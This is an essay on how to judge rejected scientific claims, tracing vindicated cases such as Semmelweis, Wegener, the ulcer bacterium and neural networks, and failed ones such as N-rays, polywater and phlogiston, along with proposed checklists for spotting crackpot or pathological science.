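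Didier Raoult was a scientific insider, one of France's most cited infectious-disease researchers, when he promoted hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Geoffrey Richard writes in *The Galileo Gambit* (2026) that Raoult sidestepped randomised trials and dismissed his critics as a dogmatic establishment. His defenders said that drug companies had turned on him because nobody could make much money from an unpatented drug. Even if the companies had that motive, it would not show that the drug worked.

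In RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, 27% of hospital patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who received only usual care. Richard reports that journals have since retracted more than twenty of Raoult's studies, and that his two-year ban on practising medicine took effect in February 2025. Richard adds that Raoult's supporters saw these measures as a witch hunt.

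The supporters had one good complaint. The most influential paper against the drug, published in The Lancet, was retracted within weeks because the company that supplied its data would not let independent auditors see them. But RECOVERY didn't use those data. Richard suggests asking whether specialists rejected a claim after fairly considering its evidence or dismissed it arbitrarily. Specialists tested hydroxychloroquine in randomised trials of the kind Raoult had avoided, so it was given fair consideration.

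### Crackpot checklists and missing counts

A few writers have tried to identify marginal theorists by how they argue. In *A Measure for Crackpots* (1964), Fred Gruenberger of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a 100-point checklist. It gave the most points to scientific habits such as public verification and controlled experiments. He took points off for what he called the Fulton non sequitur, in which people reason that the steamboat pioneer Robert Fulton was right when others laughed at him, so they must be right too.

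In the 1990s, the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote a half-joking crackpot index, in which a higher score is worse. It adds 1 point for each statement widely agreed to be false, 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo or complaining of a modern Inquisition, and 50 for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving concrete testable predictions.

Nobody appears to have tested either list. Researchers would need to score a large set of theories without knowing what became of them, then see whether the scores predicted which ones held up. Baez's first item would be a problem, because a true theory that overturned an accepted belief would also earn points under it.

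A rater scoring the item on Galileo would also need to distinguish appeals to his reasoning from appeals to his persecution, which Finocchiaro treats as different kinds of appeal. In 1953 Albert Einstein compared an argument in his own theory of relativity with Galileo's rejection of a centre of the universe. Einstein had rejected a similar kind of entity, one that was supposed to affect matter without being affected by it. Benveniste, by contrast, claimed to be persecuted as Galileo was. A rater who only searched for Galileo's name would confuse the two.

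Nobody seems to have measured how often theorists who are right compare themselves to Galileo, relative to those who are wrong, or even counted the marginal theorists. Shermer guesses that for every Galileo there are "a thousand (or ten thousand)" unknown people whose ideas fail. Browne and Kavanagh's *You're probably not Galileo* reports that the biologist Heather Heying likened unorthodox views on COVID-19 to Galileo's work but conceded that there must be thousands of failures for every Louis Pasteur. Neither figure comes from a count. Butterflies and Wheels' *Galileo, Therefore I'm Right* says that editors of philosophy magazines apparently receive many complete theories of everything, but gives no number.

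There seems to be no reliable count of the unsolicited theories that physicists receive, or of how many anyone followed up. The online archive viXra, which accepts papers with very little screening, might be a place to start because it records them before anyone knows whether their claims will hold up. But it would miss authors who never upload anything, and it includes papers that aren't revolutionary. Nobody seems to have traced what became of its papers as a group.

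Chatbots have probably made it harder to count marginal theorists. Someone can now produce a long, technical-looking theory in an afternoon, so the number of papers is a weaker guide than it used to be to how many people are writing them or how much work they put in. There seems to be no reliable count of chatbot-written theories for 2025 or 2026. If these theories are multiplying faster than specialists can read them, more theorists will be able to say truthfully that nobody has examined their claims.

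## How well celebrated vindications survive checking

People who argue from lists of wronged scientists seldom check the entries. Bill Beaty, an engineer who runs a website on amateur science, compiled a popular list of researchers whose colleagues supposedly ridiculed them before admitting they were right. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries and concluded that only about a third fitted that description.

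### Ten entries from Beaty's list

Alexander gave full credit to two entries. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén argued that plasma, a gas of charged particles, strongly influences what happens in space. Astronomers ignored his ideas for about thirty years before the ideas proved mostly correct. The American geologist J Harlen Bretz argued in the 1920s that a gigantic flood had carved the scablands, a region of bare, channelled rock in eastern Washington. Geologists expected landscapes to form slowly, and many resisted his theory for decades.

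Alexander gave two more entries half a point each. In the early 1930s Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar calculated that a sufficiently heavy star can't end its life as a white dwarf, a result that pointed towards black holes. Arthur Eddington, then Britain's most famous astronomer, attacked it in 1935. But Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly took Chandrasekhar's side, and the Royal Society made him a Fellow in 1944. Ernst Chladni, a German physicist, published a book in 1794 arguing that stones fall to Earth from space. He got half a point because most scientists accepted this within about ten years.

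The entry on the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius failed because doubts from a few examiners at one university don't amount to rejection by the scientific establishment. Arrhenius proposed in his doctoral thesis that dissolved salts contain charged atoms, and Beaty is right that his examiners only just passed him. But Arrhenius also sent his work to the world's leading chemists, and one of them, Wilhelm Ostwald, travelled to Uppsala to try to recruit him. Arrhenius became a professor about ten years later and won a Nobel Prize about ten years after that.

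Alexander also found no evidence that British scientists had called the television pioneer John Logie Baird a swindler. Robert Bakker, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, had learned the idea from his professor at Yale. Two more entries fail by Beaty's own account. He notes that nobody ridiculed James Watson and Francis Crick, or the transistor's inventors John Bardeen and Walter Brattain. He apparently included both pairs because their bosses had told them to stop. He also admits he mixed up part of the transistor story with another project. The tenth entry, on Christian Doppler, fails because Alexander found no sign of the opposition Beaty described.

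Beaty posted a reply, and Alexander added links to it and to his own answer. One difficulty is that the two men were not testing quite the same thing, as Beaty's notes on the two entries without ridicule indicate. A list of researchers who met obstruction can be accurate even if many of them met no ridicule.

Alexander's audit is a useful spot check but a weak measurement. He was the only judge, and he relied partly on Wikipedia and short online biographies. If his result counts as 3 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the whole list runs from about 7% to 65%. That interval assumes a random sample, but Alexander took the names from one end of a roughly alphabetical list. His figure is also the share of celebrated stories that fit the legend, so it would not show how often researchers revive rejected ideas even if every story fit.

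### What longer histories change

Doppler's entry shows the risk of relying on short biographies. In 1842 he proposed that a wave's frequency changes when its source and observer move relative to each other, which is why a train's horn drops in pitch as it passes. Beaty writes that physicists bitterly opposed him for two decades, but Alexander thought Doppler had died "about as prestigious and beloved as a physicist can get". Linda Hall Library's *Christian Doppler* could give a reader the same impression, as it describes his rapid rise, his appointment in Vienna and his move to Venice because of lung disease.

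*The fall and rise of the Doppler effect* (Nolte, 2020) describes how the mathematician Joseph Petzval attacked Doppler's theory before the Austrian Academy of Sciences in 1852. The Dutch scientist Christoph Buys Ballot had already tested the theory on sound seven years earlier by putting trumpeters on a moving train. Musicians beside the track heard the note half a tone higher as the train approached and half a tone lower as it went away. The academy nevertheless sided with Petzval and pronounced the theory "false, as has been demonstrated". Ten days later Doppler lost the directorship of Vienna's physics institute, and he died within months.

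Beaty's version isn't quite right either. According to Schuster's *Josef Maximilian Petzval* (2017), nobody in Vienna criticised the theory until after Doppler's appointment there in 1850, so Viennese scientists neglected it for years before they rejected it. Beaty says physicists objected because the theory contradicted the ether, but Petzval's mistake was to treat a moving source as a moving medium, as the physicist Ernst Mach explained in 1860 and 1861. Doppler was also an insider. Andreas von Ettingshausen, who succeeded him as director, had defended him at the academy, so Doppler's failing health may have contributed as much to his replacement as the vote did.

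Chladni's story also changes in the longer history given by Marvin (2007) in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*. He spent three weeks in a library at Göttingen in 1793 collecting old reports, including 18 of falling stones or iron. Beaty mistakenly has him inspecting the stones themselves in the early 1800s. Critics dismissed the reports as folk tales, but people then saw stones fall on four widely publicised occasions between 1794 and 1798. In 1802 the chemist Edward Howard reported nickel both in the fallen stones and in masses of iron that Chladni thought had also fallen from the sky. Nearly 3,000 stones landed at L'Aigle in Normandy in April 1803, which convinced the last sceptics.

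Chladni waited nine years for vindication if his central claim was that stones fall from the sky. But he also claimed that they came from beyond the Moon, and others argued for decades that they formed in the atmosphere or flew out of lunar volcanoes. Marvin dates conclusive evidence that they come from within the solar system to the 1950s. If their origin beyond the Moon was his central claim, vindication took more than 150 years.

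Bretz waited decades for his flood hypothesis to be accepted, but he was never an outsider. He taught geology at the University of Chicago and took students into the scablands from 1922. Victor Baker's *The Spokane Flood debates* (2008) notes that Bretz carefully avoided mentioning a catastrophe in his first paper on the region. In 1923 he gained tenure and became an editor of the Journal of Geology. According to Baker's *J Harlen Bretz the cataclysmic Late Pleistocene mega flooding origin* (2023), that put him in a position to approve his own paper on the flood.

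His critics also reasonably asked where the water had come from. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Legacy* cites a 1925 calculation that 39 cubic miles of water a day must have passed one point on the route. Even a sudden melting of all the ice to the north could not have supplied that much. The water came from a glacial lake in Montana that drained when its ice dam failed. Joseph Pardee of the US Geological Survey had drawn attention to the lake in 1910 and suggested it to Bretz as the source before a public debate in 1927, but he did not publish evidence of its rapid draining until 1940. *Bretz, J Harlen*, an Encyclopedia.com entry, puts the lake's volume at about 600 cubic miles, enough to sustain the calculated flow for about two weeks. It adds that survey data from an irrigation project in the 1950s and the discovery of giant ripple marks on the scabland gravel helped convince the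 sceptics.

With these corrections, the audit's result depends heavily on the judge's criteria. Giving Doppler a full point raises the total to 4 out of 10, and also leaving out the two entries that Beaty says involved no ridicule makes it 4 out of 8. But counting only outsiders would exclude Bretz, Chandrasekhar and Doppler, leaving few of the ten. Even Alfvén's full point is generous, because Beaty writes that plasma physics matters at least as much as gravity in galaxies, whereas astronomers still explain the motions of galaxies mainly by gravity.

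Other writers have reached similar conclusions less systematically. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a post on a University of Richmond blog, makes the strongest claim, that such vindications never happen "to a truly excellent approximation". Its author allows that Wegener might be an exception but admits knowing almost nothing about that history. Bretz is a second exception, so "never" is too strong.

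*Rebels, Mavericks, and Heretics in Biology*, from Was Darwin Wrong?, reviews a book of the same name about dissenting biologists. The reviewer finds eleven scientists in the book who neither won a Nobel Prize nor were ridiculed by their colleagues, and four whom the editors seem to consider unsuccessful. The book is unusual in including any failures, but the editors still chose whom to include.

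### Semmelweis and handwashing

In the popular story of Ignaz Semmelweis, doctors ridiculed him for telling them to wash their hands, and he died in an asylum before anyone believed him. The website Science-Based Medicine calls the usual account "conventional mythology". *Prophets Without Honor*, an essay in the Journal of Scientific Exploration, repeats the popular story. It also lists as a wronged prophet J. Thomas Looney, an English schoolmaster who argued that the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays.

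Semmelweis was an insider who in 1846 became assistant in the First Obstetrical Clinic of the Vienna General Hospital. About 11% of mothers died there that year, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 3% in the second clinic, where midwives trained. In 1847 his friend Jakob Kolletschka died of a similar illness after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis realised that the midwives did no dissections, while doctors and students were going straight from dissecting corpses to examining women in labour. He concluded that the doctors and students carried "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and in May he made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The death rate fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June, and for the whole of 1848 it was a little over 1%.

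Several of Vienna's leading doctors supported Ignaz Semmelweis, including Josef Skoda and Ferdinand von Hebra. Many other doctors rejected his theory, and some of them surely disliked hearing that they had killed their patients. But he went further than his evidence when he claimed that decaying animal matter caused every case of childbed fever, because doctors knew of outbreaks with no obvious link to corpses. Some British doctors thought he was only repeating what they already believed, that the fever was contagious. Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen had argued in 1795 that doctors and midwives carried it between patients, and Oliver Wendell Holmes made the same argument in Boston in 1843.

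Semmelweis also made his theory hard to assess. He published no full account of it until 1861, fourteen years after his discovery, and then wrote open letters accusing his opponents of murder. He died in 1865. Joseph Lister introduced antiseptic surgery two years later, drawing on Louis Pasteur's work on germs and apparently without knowing about Semmelweis. In 1879 Pasteur showed that patients with childbed fever carried chains of bacteria, and disinfection became normal practice in maternity wards during the 1880s.

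Of the four famous cases considered here, Semmelweis's reflects worst on the specialists. They could object to his explanation, but hospitals didn't have to accept it to try handwashing and count the deaths. Women kept dying of childbed fever for more than thirty years while doctors waited for a better theory of why handwashing worked.

### Wegener and continental drift

Wegener fits the legend better than the others because he was an outsider and most geologists rejected his theory. But he was wrong about the mechanism, and he relied on measurements suggesting that Greenland was moving west by metres a year, which was hundreds of times too fast.

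The lack of a known mechanism may not fully explain why geologists rejected continental drift. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes pointed out that geologists had accepted other phenomena, such as ice ages, before anyone agreed on their cause. By the end of the 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had also suggested that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth could carry the continents. Oreskes argued that drift conflicted with how American geologists thought science should work, because they distrusted a bold theory whose author seemed to be looking for facts to support it. If she is right, the opposition came partly from American geologists' professional habits as well as from the weakness of Wegener's case.

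Work on drift never stopped. Wegener's ally Alexander Du Toit published a book defending it in 1937, and Holmes included it in a widely used textbook in 1944. In the 1950s British physicists measured the magnetism that old rocks had acquired when they formed. The results from Europe and North America were consistent only if the two continents had moved apart.

The decisive evidence came from the sea floor. Ships towed magnetometers, which the military had developed to find submarines, and recorded stripes of alternating magnetism in the rock. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained that new sea floor formed at mid-ocean ridges and spread outwards, and that the stripes recorded reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. Later surveys found matching patterns on both sides of the ridges. Geologists had accepted plate tectonics by the late 1960s, about 55 years after Wegener's first articles.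 Very few of the people who collected the evidence had set out to prove him right.

### Marshall and Warren on ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981. They came to suspect that the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused most stomach and duodenal ulcers. Doctors at the time generally blamed stomach acid, often made worse by stress, and treated ulcers with drugs that reduced the acid.

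The Lancet printed letters from Robin Warren and Barry Marshall about the bacterium Helicobacter pylori in 1983 and their full paper in 1984, though the Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down Marshall's abstract for a meeting in 1983. In the best-known version of the story, the profession laughed at them until Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria to prove that it caused stomach disease. Kimball Atwood, an American doctor, argued in Skeptical Inquirer in 2004 that their ostracism was largely a myth, because researchers in many countries had started to investigate the bacterium almost at once.

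Their critics had sensible reasons for doubt. Many people carried the bacterium without having an ulcer, and it might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. The American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer had searched more than a thousand stomach samples in 1954 and found no such bacteria, but he used a stain that shows them poorly. Warren used a silver stain that made them easy to see.

Marshall's experiment of drinking the bacterium showed only that it could inflame a healthy stomach, which is less than people often suppose. He did not develop an ulcer. A trial he and his colleagues published in 1988 was much better evidence of a link between the bacterium and ulcers. They treated 100 patients with both the bacterium and a duodenal ulcer. Ulcers healed in 92% of patients whose bacteria disappeared and in 61% of those whose bacteria persisted. Over the next year, ulcers returned in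 21% of the first group and 84% of the second.

Other groups found similar results. In 1994, ten years after the Lancet paper, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Much of the delay was spent running trials that followed patients for months or years, which doctors needed before they changed a standard treatment.

### Neural networks after 1969

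A neural network is a computer model made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced an early version called the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. He was an insider, and his approach attracted considerable support and hype. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the Navy expected the machine's successors to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

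In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple neural networks could do. They proved that networks with one layer of adjustable connections can't perform some simple tasks, such as telling whether an odd number of inputs are switched on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody then had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert also guessed that extending the work to several layers would probably be "sterile", which turned out to be badly wrong, although their theorems are still correct.

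American funding for neural network research and interest in it shrank, although some of the decline had begun before the book appeared. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the participants, argued in 1996 that the usual history exaggerates how completely the research stopped. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States all kept working on neural networks through the 1970s.

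The revival came in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train neural networks with several layers. The method works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Other researchers had worked out versions of it earlier but attracted little notice. In the 1990s many researchers turned to rival techniques that were easier to analyse and often performed as well on the small datasets of the time.

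Neural networks gained general acceptance only after 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered one in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the best rival. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled images using two graphics processors designed for video games. Neither the images nor the processors existed in 1969, so Minsky and Papert's contemporaries could not have run that test. Specialists at the time could reasonably doubt the large promises, but they had little reason to assume that more layers wouldn't help.

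### What the four cases have in common

| | Handwashing | Continental drift | Bacteria and ulcers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the proponent an outsider? | No | Yes | Partly: both had medical posts but were new to ulcer research | No |
| Rejection or neglect? | Rejection, with eminent supporters | Rejection, especially in the United States | Brief rejection, then rapid testing | Rejection, partly on a guess |
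| Did work stop? | No, but others developed it separately | No | No | No, but it shrank twice |
| Time to acceptance | Over 30 years | About 55 years | About 10 years | About 43 years from *Perceptrons* |
| What changed minds? | Germ theory and antiseptic surgery | Rock magnetism and sea-floor surveys | Trials of antibiotics | Better training methods, more data and faster chips |
| Were early objections reasonable? | Some, but not as grounds for refusing to try washing | Yes, about speed and mechanism | Yes, about cause and effect | Yes about single layers, weak about several |

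Of the four cases, only Wegener's plainly involved an outsider. Specialists rejected all four ideas, but never unanimously. Each idea had trained supporters, and someone was always working on it or something close to it. The critics were right about at least one point in each case.

Alexander estimated that recognition takes perhaps ten years on average and "very rarely as long as thirty". Three of these four cases took longer than thirty years, but that doesn't refute him, because a long wait helps make a story famous. The features the four share may not help identify which ideas are right, since wrong ideas can also have trained supporters and decades of continuous work.

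### New evidence and persistence

New evidence seems to have mattered more to these vindications than the scientists' persistence, which admirers often credit. Doppler, Semmelweis, Wegener and Rosenblatt all died before specialists accepted their central claims, so their own persistence can't have been what finally won the argument. Much of the evidence that persuaded specialists came from tools and projects with other purposes, such as submarine detection, irrigation and video games.

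That is partly true by definition, however, because vindication requires evidence. A better test is whether convincing evidence already existed when specialists rejected the idea. For neural networks, it clearly didn't. Wegener had good evidence from fossils and rocks that the continents had once been joined, but the measurements that ruled out other explanations came decades later. Marshall and Warren showed in 1984 that the bacteria and ulcers occurred together, but not that removing the bacteria prevented relapses.

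The cases of Doppler and Semmelweis are harder to explain this way. Buys Ballot had confirmed Doppler's effect for sound in an experiment with trumpeters before the Vienna academy voted against it, and death rates in Semmelweis's clinic had already fallen when his critics dismissed his theory. In both cases specialists overlooked good evidence because it came with an explanation they disliked. Specialists who say they are only waiting for better data may sometimes be misjudging the data they already have.

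Persistence also helped when it took the form of further research. Marshall ran a trial, and the researchers who stayed with neural networks had working methods ready when large datasets and fast processors arrived. Mach built two devices to demonstrate the Doppler effect for sound, although Petzval told him he was throwing away his career. If they had all given up, acceptance would probably have come later. Jacques Benveniste also persisted, but his claims about water's memory failed.

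The case of John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, shows how little persistence can achieve without good evidence, even for someone who is largely right. He began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, more than twenty years before Marshall and Warren met, and reportedly treated thousands of patients. The Journal of the American Medical Association rejected his paper, and the Greek authorities fined him. He had no bacterium to show his critics and no controlled trial, so they couldn't easily tell his results from those of the many doctors whose favourite remedies did nothing. He died in 1980. Medical historians took an interest in him only after Marshall and Warren succeeded.

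## Why N-rays, polywater and phlogiston stayed dead

John Lykoudis was largely right about ulcers but had little evidence that other doctors could check, whereas René Blondlot had dozens of witnesses to a kind of radiation that doesn't exist. Blondlot was a professor of physics at Nancy, in eastern France, whose colleagues respected him for measuring the speed of electrical waves. He announced the new radiation in 1903 and called it N-rays after the city.

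### Blondlot's glowing screen

Blondlot had been trying to find out whether X-rays vibrate in a particular direction. He used a small electric spark as a detector and watched for changes in its brightness. The spark brightened in some positions, but it also brightened when he passed the rays through a quartz prism that seemed to bend them. As far as anyone knew, prisms couldn't bend X-rays, so he concluded that he had found something else.

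Blondlot soon added a second detector, a patch of calcium sulphide, which glows faintly for a while after exposure to light. An observer sat in the dark until his eyes adjusted, then judged, without looking straight at the patch, whether it became slightly brighter when N-rays reached it. From these judgements Blondlot concluded that the Sun, some gas lamps and hardened steel gave off the rays, and that they passed through aluminium but not through water.

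Human eyes are bad at judging the brightness of a faint glow, which seems to come and go as people watch it. It also looks brighter from the corner of the eye, because the cells that work best in dim light lie outside the centre of the retina. The German physicist Otto Lummer soon offered roughly this explanation for N-rays. Blondlot also had photographs in which a spark looked brighter with the rays than without them, but the person timing the exposures knew which images were supposed to come out brighter.

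Most of the confirmations came from France. Augustin Charpentier, a medical physicist at Nancy, reported that nerves and muscles gave off N-rays. Jean Becquerel, whose father Henri had discovered radioactivity, also published on them. Lord Kelvin and William Crookes in Britain and Heinrich Rubens in Germany looked for the rays without success.

Accounts of the affair put the number of people who confirmed the rays anywhere from 40 to more than 100, apparently because they count different things. In a 1980 study, the historian Mary Jo Nye found that about 100 scientists and doctors wrote some 300 papers on N-rays between 1903 and 1906, and that at least 40 people said they had seen them. The larger figure therefore includes authors who never claimed to have seen the rays. Even the reported sightings added little evidence to Blondlot's own, because the other observers used his method and knew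 what they were supposed to see.

Robert Wood, an American physicist at Johns Hopkins University, visited Nancy in September 1904 after failing to see N-rays himself. He blocked the rays with his hand at moments of his choosing, and the observers couldn't tell when. Blondlot then showed him an aluminium prism that supposedly spread the rays into separate beams. To locate each beam, the observer moved a thin glowing strip across its path in the dark and noted where the strip brightened. Wood secretly removed the prism, and the observer still reported beams in the same places.

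Wood published his account in Nature that month. Kelvin had failed to see the rays, but his eyes or his apparatus might not have been good enough. Wood's test ruled out that explanation because he used Blondlot's own equipment and people who said they could see the effect. The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore fairly cautioned in 1993 that the famous story depends heavily on Wood's own telling. But Wood wasn't the only sceptic, and Blondlot had a chance to answer him. The French magazine Revue scientifique proposed that he pick out which of two sealed boxes held hardened steel and which held lead. Blondlot declined in 1906, saying the phenomena were too delicate for such a trial. By then almost everyone else had stopped publishing on N-rays.

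### Polywater and the sweaty shirt

More laboratories worked on polywater, and scientists took longer to reject it. Nikolai Fedyakin, who worked at a technical institute in the Soviet town of Kostroma, reported in 1962 that water condensing inside very thin glass tubes differed from ordinary water. Boris Derjaguin, a leading physical chemist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, took up the work with him. According to Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, they found that the liquid was denser and thicker than water, froze into a glassy solid at about −50°C and boiled at about 300°C.

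To make polywater, researchers placed freshly drawn tubes in air almost saturated with water vapour. After a few days, some liquid had condensed inside. They let the ordinary water evaporate, and the thick residue was the polywater. This last step should have worried people more than it did, because evaporation also leaves behind anything dissolved in the water.

Few scientists outside the Soviet Union paid attention until Derjaguin presented the work at international meetings in the late 1960s. Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland, Robert Stromberg of the US National Bureau of Standards and their colleagues then measured which wavelengths of infrared light the substance absorbed. This pattern, called a spectrum, depends on a molecule's shape and bonds, and it looked nothing like water's. In 1969 they proposed that the water molecules had linked into a network of hexagons, which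 would make the substance a polymer, hence the name "polywater".

Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted the publications that followed. He found nine from 1962 to 1965, and then these:

| Year | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications on polywater | 8 | 18 | 20 | 55 | 132 | 129 | 56 | 13 | 5 |

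Ackermann counted 445 papers on polywater, and nearly three-fifths of them appeared in 1970 and 1971. The count doesn't separate supporting papers from critical ones, so the peak shows how much attention the claim received but is weak evidence of how many scientists believed it.

Denis Rousseau was an enthusiast for polywater before he became one of its critics. He and Sergio Porto, at the University of Southern California, had wondered whether it might form naturally in small pores and even prolong life. When they aimed a laser at a sample to measure how it scattered light, the sample turned into black char, which water does not do. A preliminary analysis also found sodium.

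Rousseau moved to Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1969, where chemists helped him analyse his polywater samples. He reports that the samples contained up to 60% sodium, 15% chlorine and 15% sulphate. Derjaguin's colleague V. L. Talrose had already found contamination in 25 samples that Derjaguin gave him, which contained about as much fatty material as polywater. Derjaguin replied that only those 25 samples were dirty, and the analysis appeared in an obscure journal.

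Supporters treated Rousseau's results in the same way. They accepted that his samples were contaminated but said that theirs were not. He couldn't analyse every sample, so another report of impurities could not settle the matter. He could, however, challenge their best evidence, the infrared spectrum.

Polywater's proponents said its spectrum came from vibrating hydrogen and oxygen atoms. In heavy water, a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, and heavier atoms vibrate at different frequencies, so polywater made from heavy water should have had a different spectrum. Rousseau made some, and its spectrum was identical to that of ordinary polywater, so whatever produced the spectrum wasn't water. He then played a game of handball, wrung out his shirt into a flask and measured the spectrum of his sweat, which closely resembled that of polywater. He concluded that organic material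 had condensed on the surfaces of the freshly drawn tubes.

Rousseau says that nearly all polywater research stopped once he published his findings in 1971. Ackermann's figures show 56 publications in 1972, which suggests a slightly slower end, although some were probably already on their way to print. Derjaguin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained polywater's strange properties.

Rousseau won the dispute he is recalling, but his complaint that people ignored an obvious theoretical problem seems right. If water changed so easily into a more stable form, much of the world's water should already have done so. Kurt Vonnegut had recognized this in his novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a new form of ice freezes all the water on Earth.

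### Trying to recognise a failure by its signs

Wood and Rousseau both needed access to the disputed effect. Ackermann hoped that outsiders to a dispute could recognise a failing idea from how its literature grows, without doing any experiments. He checked six proposed signs of a "failed information epidemic" (a burst of research that dies without leaving a lasting field) against two known failures, polywater and cold fusion.

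| Proposed sign | Polywater | Cold fusion | Ackermann's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or a few papers start the burst | Yes, five papers | Yes, two papers | Distinctive, but almost true by definition |
| The number of authors rises and falls quickly | Yes | Yes | Distinctive, but it closely follows the number of papers |
| Several disciplines take part | Yes | Yes | Possibly distinctive, but he had no good benchmark |
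| The number of papers rises and falls quickly | Yes | Yes | The best supported of the six |
| Most papers appear in journals that publish quickly | In only three of 13 years | No | Unclear, perhaps useful while the burst is growing |
| Papers have more authors than usual | In only three of 13 years | In only five of 13 years | Not distinctive |

He compared these cases with the Science Citation Index, which covers all of science. The index didn't report its total number of authors for 1966 to 1979, a period that includes almost the entire polywater affair, so he estimated the missing figures from the years on either side. For the sign about disciplines, he simply assumed that in ordinary research at least half the papers belong to a single discipline.

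The choice of benchmark matters more than these gaps. Science as a whole grows slowly, so any exciting new topic will look unusual beside it, even a sound one. Pulsars, for example, are real spinning stars, yet a study that Ackermann himself cites found that the first two years of pulsar research had a few founding papers, rapid growth and heavy use of fast journals. He also mentions high-temperature superconductivity, another real discovery that set off a rush of papers.

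Ackermann would have needed to know how often each sign appears in successful bursts to tell them from failed ones. If a rapid rise in papers is nearly as common in successful bursts as in failed ones, it is almost no evidence of failure. The fall in papers would distinguish the two much better, but nobody can see it until researchers have started to leave. Ackermann also defines a failed burst partly by the decline in publication, so using it as a sign comes close to restating the outcome. He does say that researchers would need to study many more cases.

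The physical chemist Irving Langmuir had tried to identify failures by how scientists behave. In a 1953 lecture he used the term "pathological science" for research in which honest scientists fool themselves, and gave N-rays as one example. His six symptoms included an effect that stays close to the limit of detection however strong its supposed cause, claims of great accuracy, fantastic theories, and excuses improvised to answer criticism.

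Rousseau condensed Langmuir's list into two traits, a barely detectable effect and a readiness to ignore established theory. He added a third that he considers the most important, which is that the investigators avoid the experiment that could prove them wrong or refuse to accept the result when someone else does it. Blondlot fits this well because he refused the sealed boxes. Derjaguin is a more mixed case because he did hand over samples for analysis, but he wrongly dismissed the result.

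One objection to the label "pathological science" is that people apply it only once they know how a dispute ended. Langmuir's sixth symptom is that the ratio of supporters to critics rises to about half and then falls to oblivion, which lends the objection some support because nobody can check for that fall in advance. The chemist Henry Bauer argued in 2002 that the label should be dropped, because the conduct of the people who studied N-rays and polywater was hard to distinguish from that of scientists who make revolutionary discoveries.

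Several vindicated scientists showed these traits. Wegener ignored established theory and relied on crude measurements of Greenland's movement, and Galileo made excuses for his theory of the tides. A rater who knew only these facts would have had good reason to call both men's work pathological.

The objection applies less to Rousseau's third trait than to the others, because people can look for it while a dispute is still open. Anyone could have noticed in 1906 that Blondlot had turned down a simple test, whereas Marshall ran a trial of antibiotics that might have gone against him. Even so, critics and supporters may disagree about what counts as a fair test. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the "experimenter's regress", and Labinger and Weininger discuss it alongside Langmuir's label in *Controversy in Chemistry*. Scientists usually judge whether an experiment was done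 properly by checking whether it gave the right result, but when they are arguing about whether an effect exists, they don't agree on what the right result is.

The polywater dispute was stuck in this regress as long as each side could say the other's samples were different. Rousseau got out of it by testing what his opponents' own theory predicted about heavy water. Wood similarly tested whether Blondlot's observers could do what they claimed.

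### What phlogiston explained

Phlogiston doesn't fit Langmuir's description at all. People could see its supposed effects in any fireplace, and it was the established theory for most of the eighteenth century.

Chemists of the time thought that substances owed their properties to ingredients called principles. Labinger and Weininger describe how Georg Ernst Stahl, a professor of medicine at Halle in Germany, made phlogiston the principle of burning. In his theory, wood and charcoal burn because they contain phlogiston, which burning releases. A metal heated in air also loses phlogiston and crumbles into a powder, then called a calx and now called an oxide. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, transfers phlogiston to the calx and turns it back into metal.

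Miners and smelters had long known that charcoal could extract metals from their ores, and phlogiston theory explained why. It also explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar, since the air inside could hold only so much phlogiston. Stahl realised that the change from metal to calx was a slow form of burning, and even his firmest opponents accepted this as an important discovery. He grouped breathing with these processes too. Modern chemists agree that they belong together, but say that they involve gaining oxygen rather than losing phlogiston.

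Jean Rey established in 1630, before Stahl was born, that metals gain weight when they turn into calx. The usual story credits Antoine Lavoisier with this discovery and says it refuted the phlogiston theory, because a metal that loses an ingredient should get lighter. Supporters of phlogiston had several answers. A common one was that phlogiston was lighter than air, and that air moved into the spaces it left inside the metal, so the metal would gain more weight than it lost. The gain also wasn't consistent, because some calxes got lighter in very hot furnaces as part of the material boiled off.

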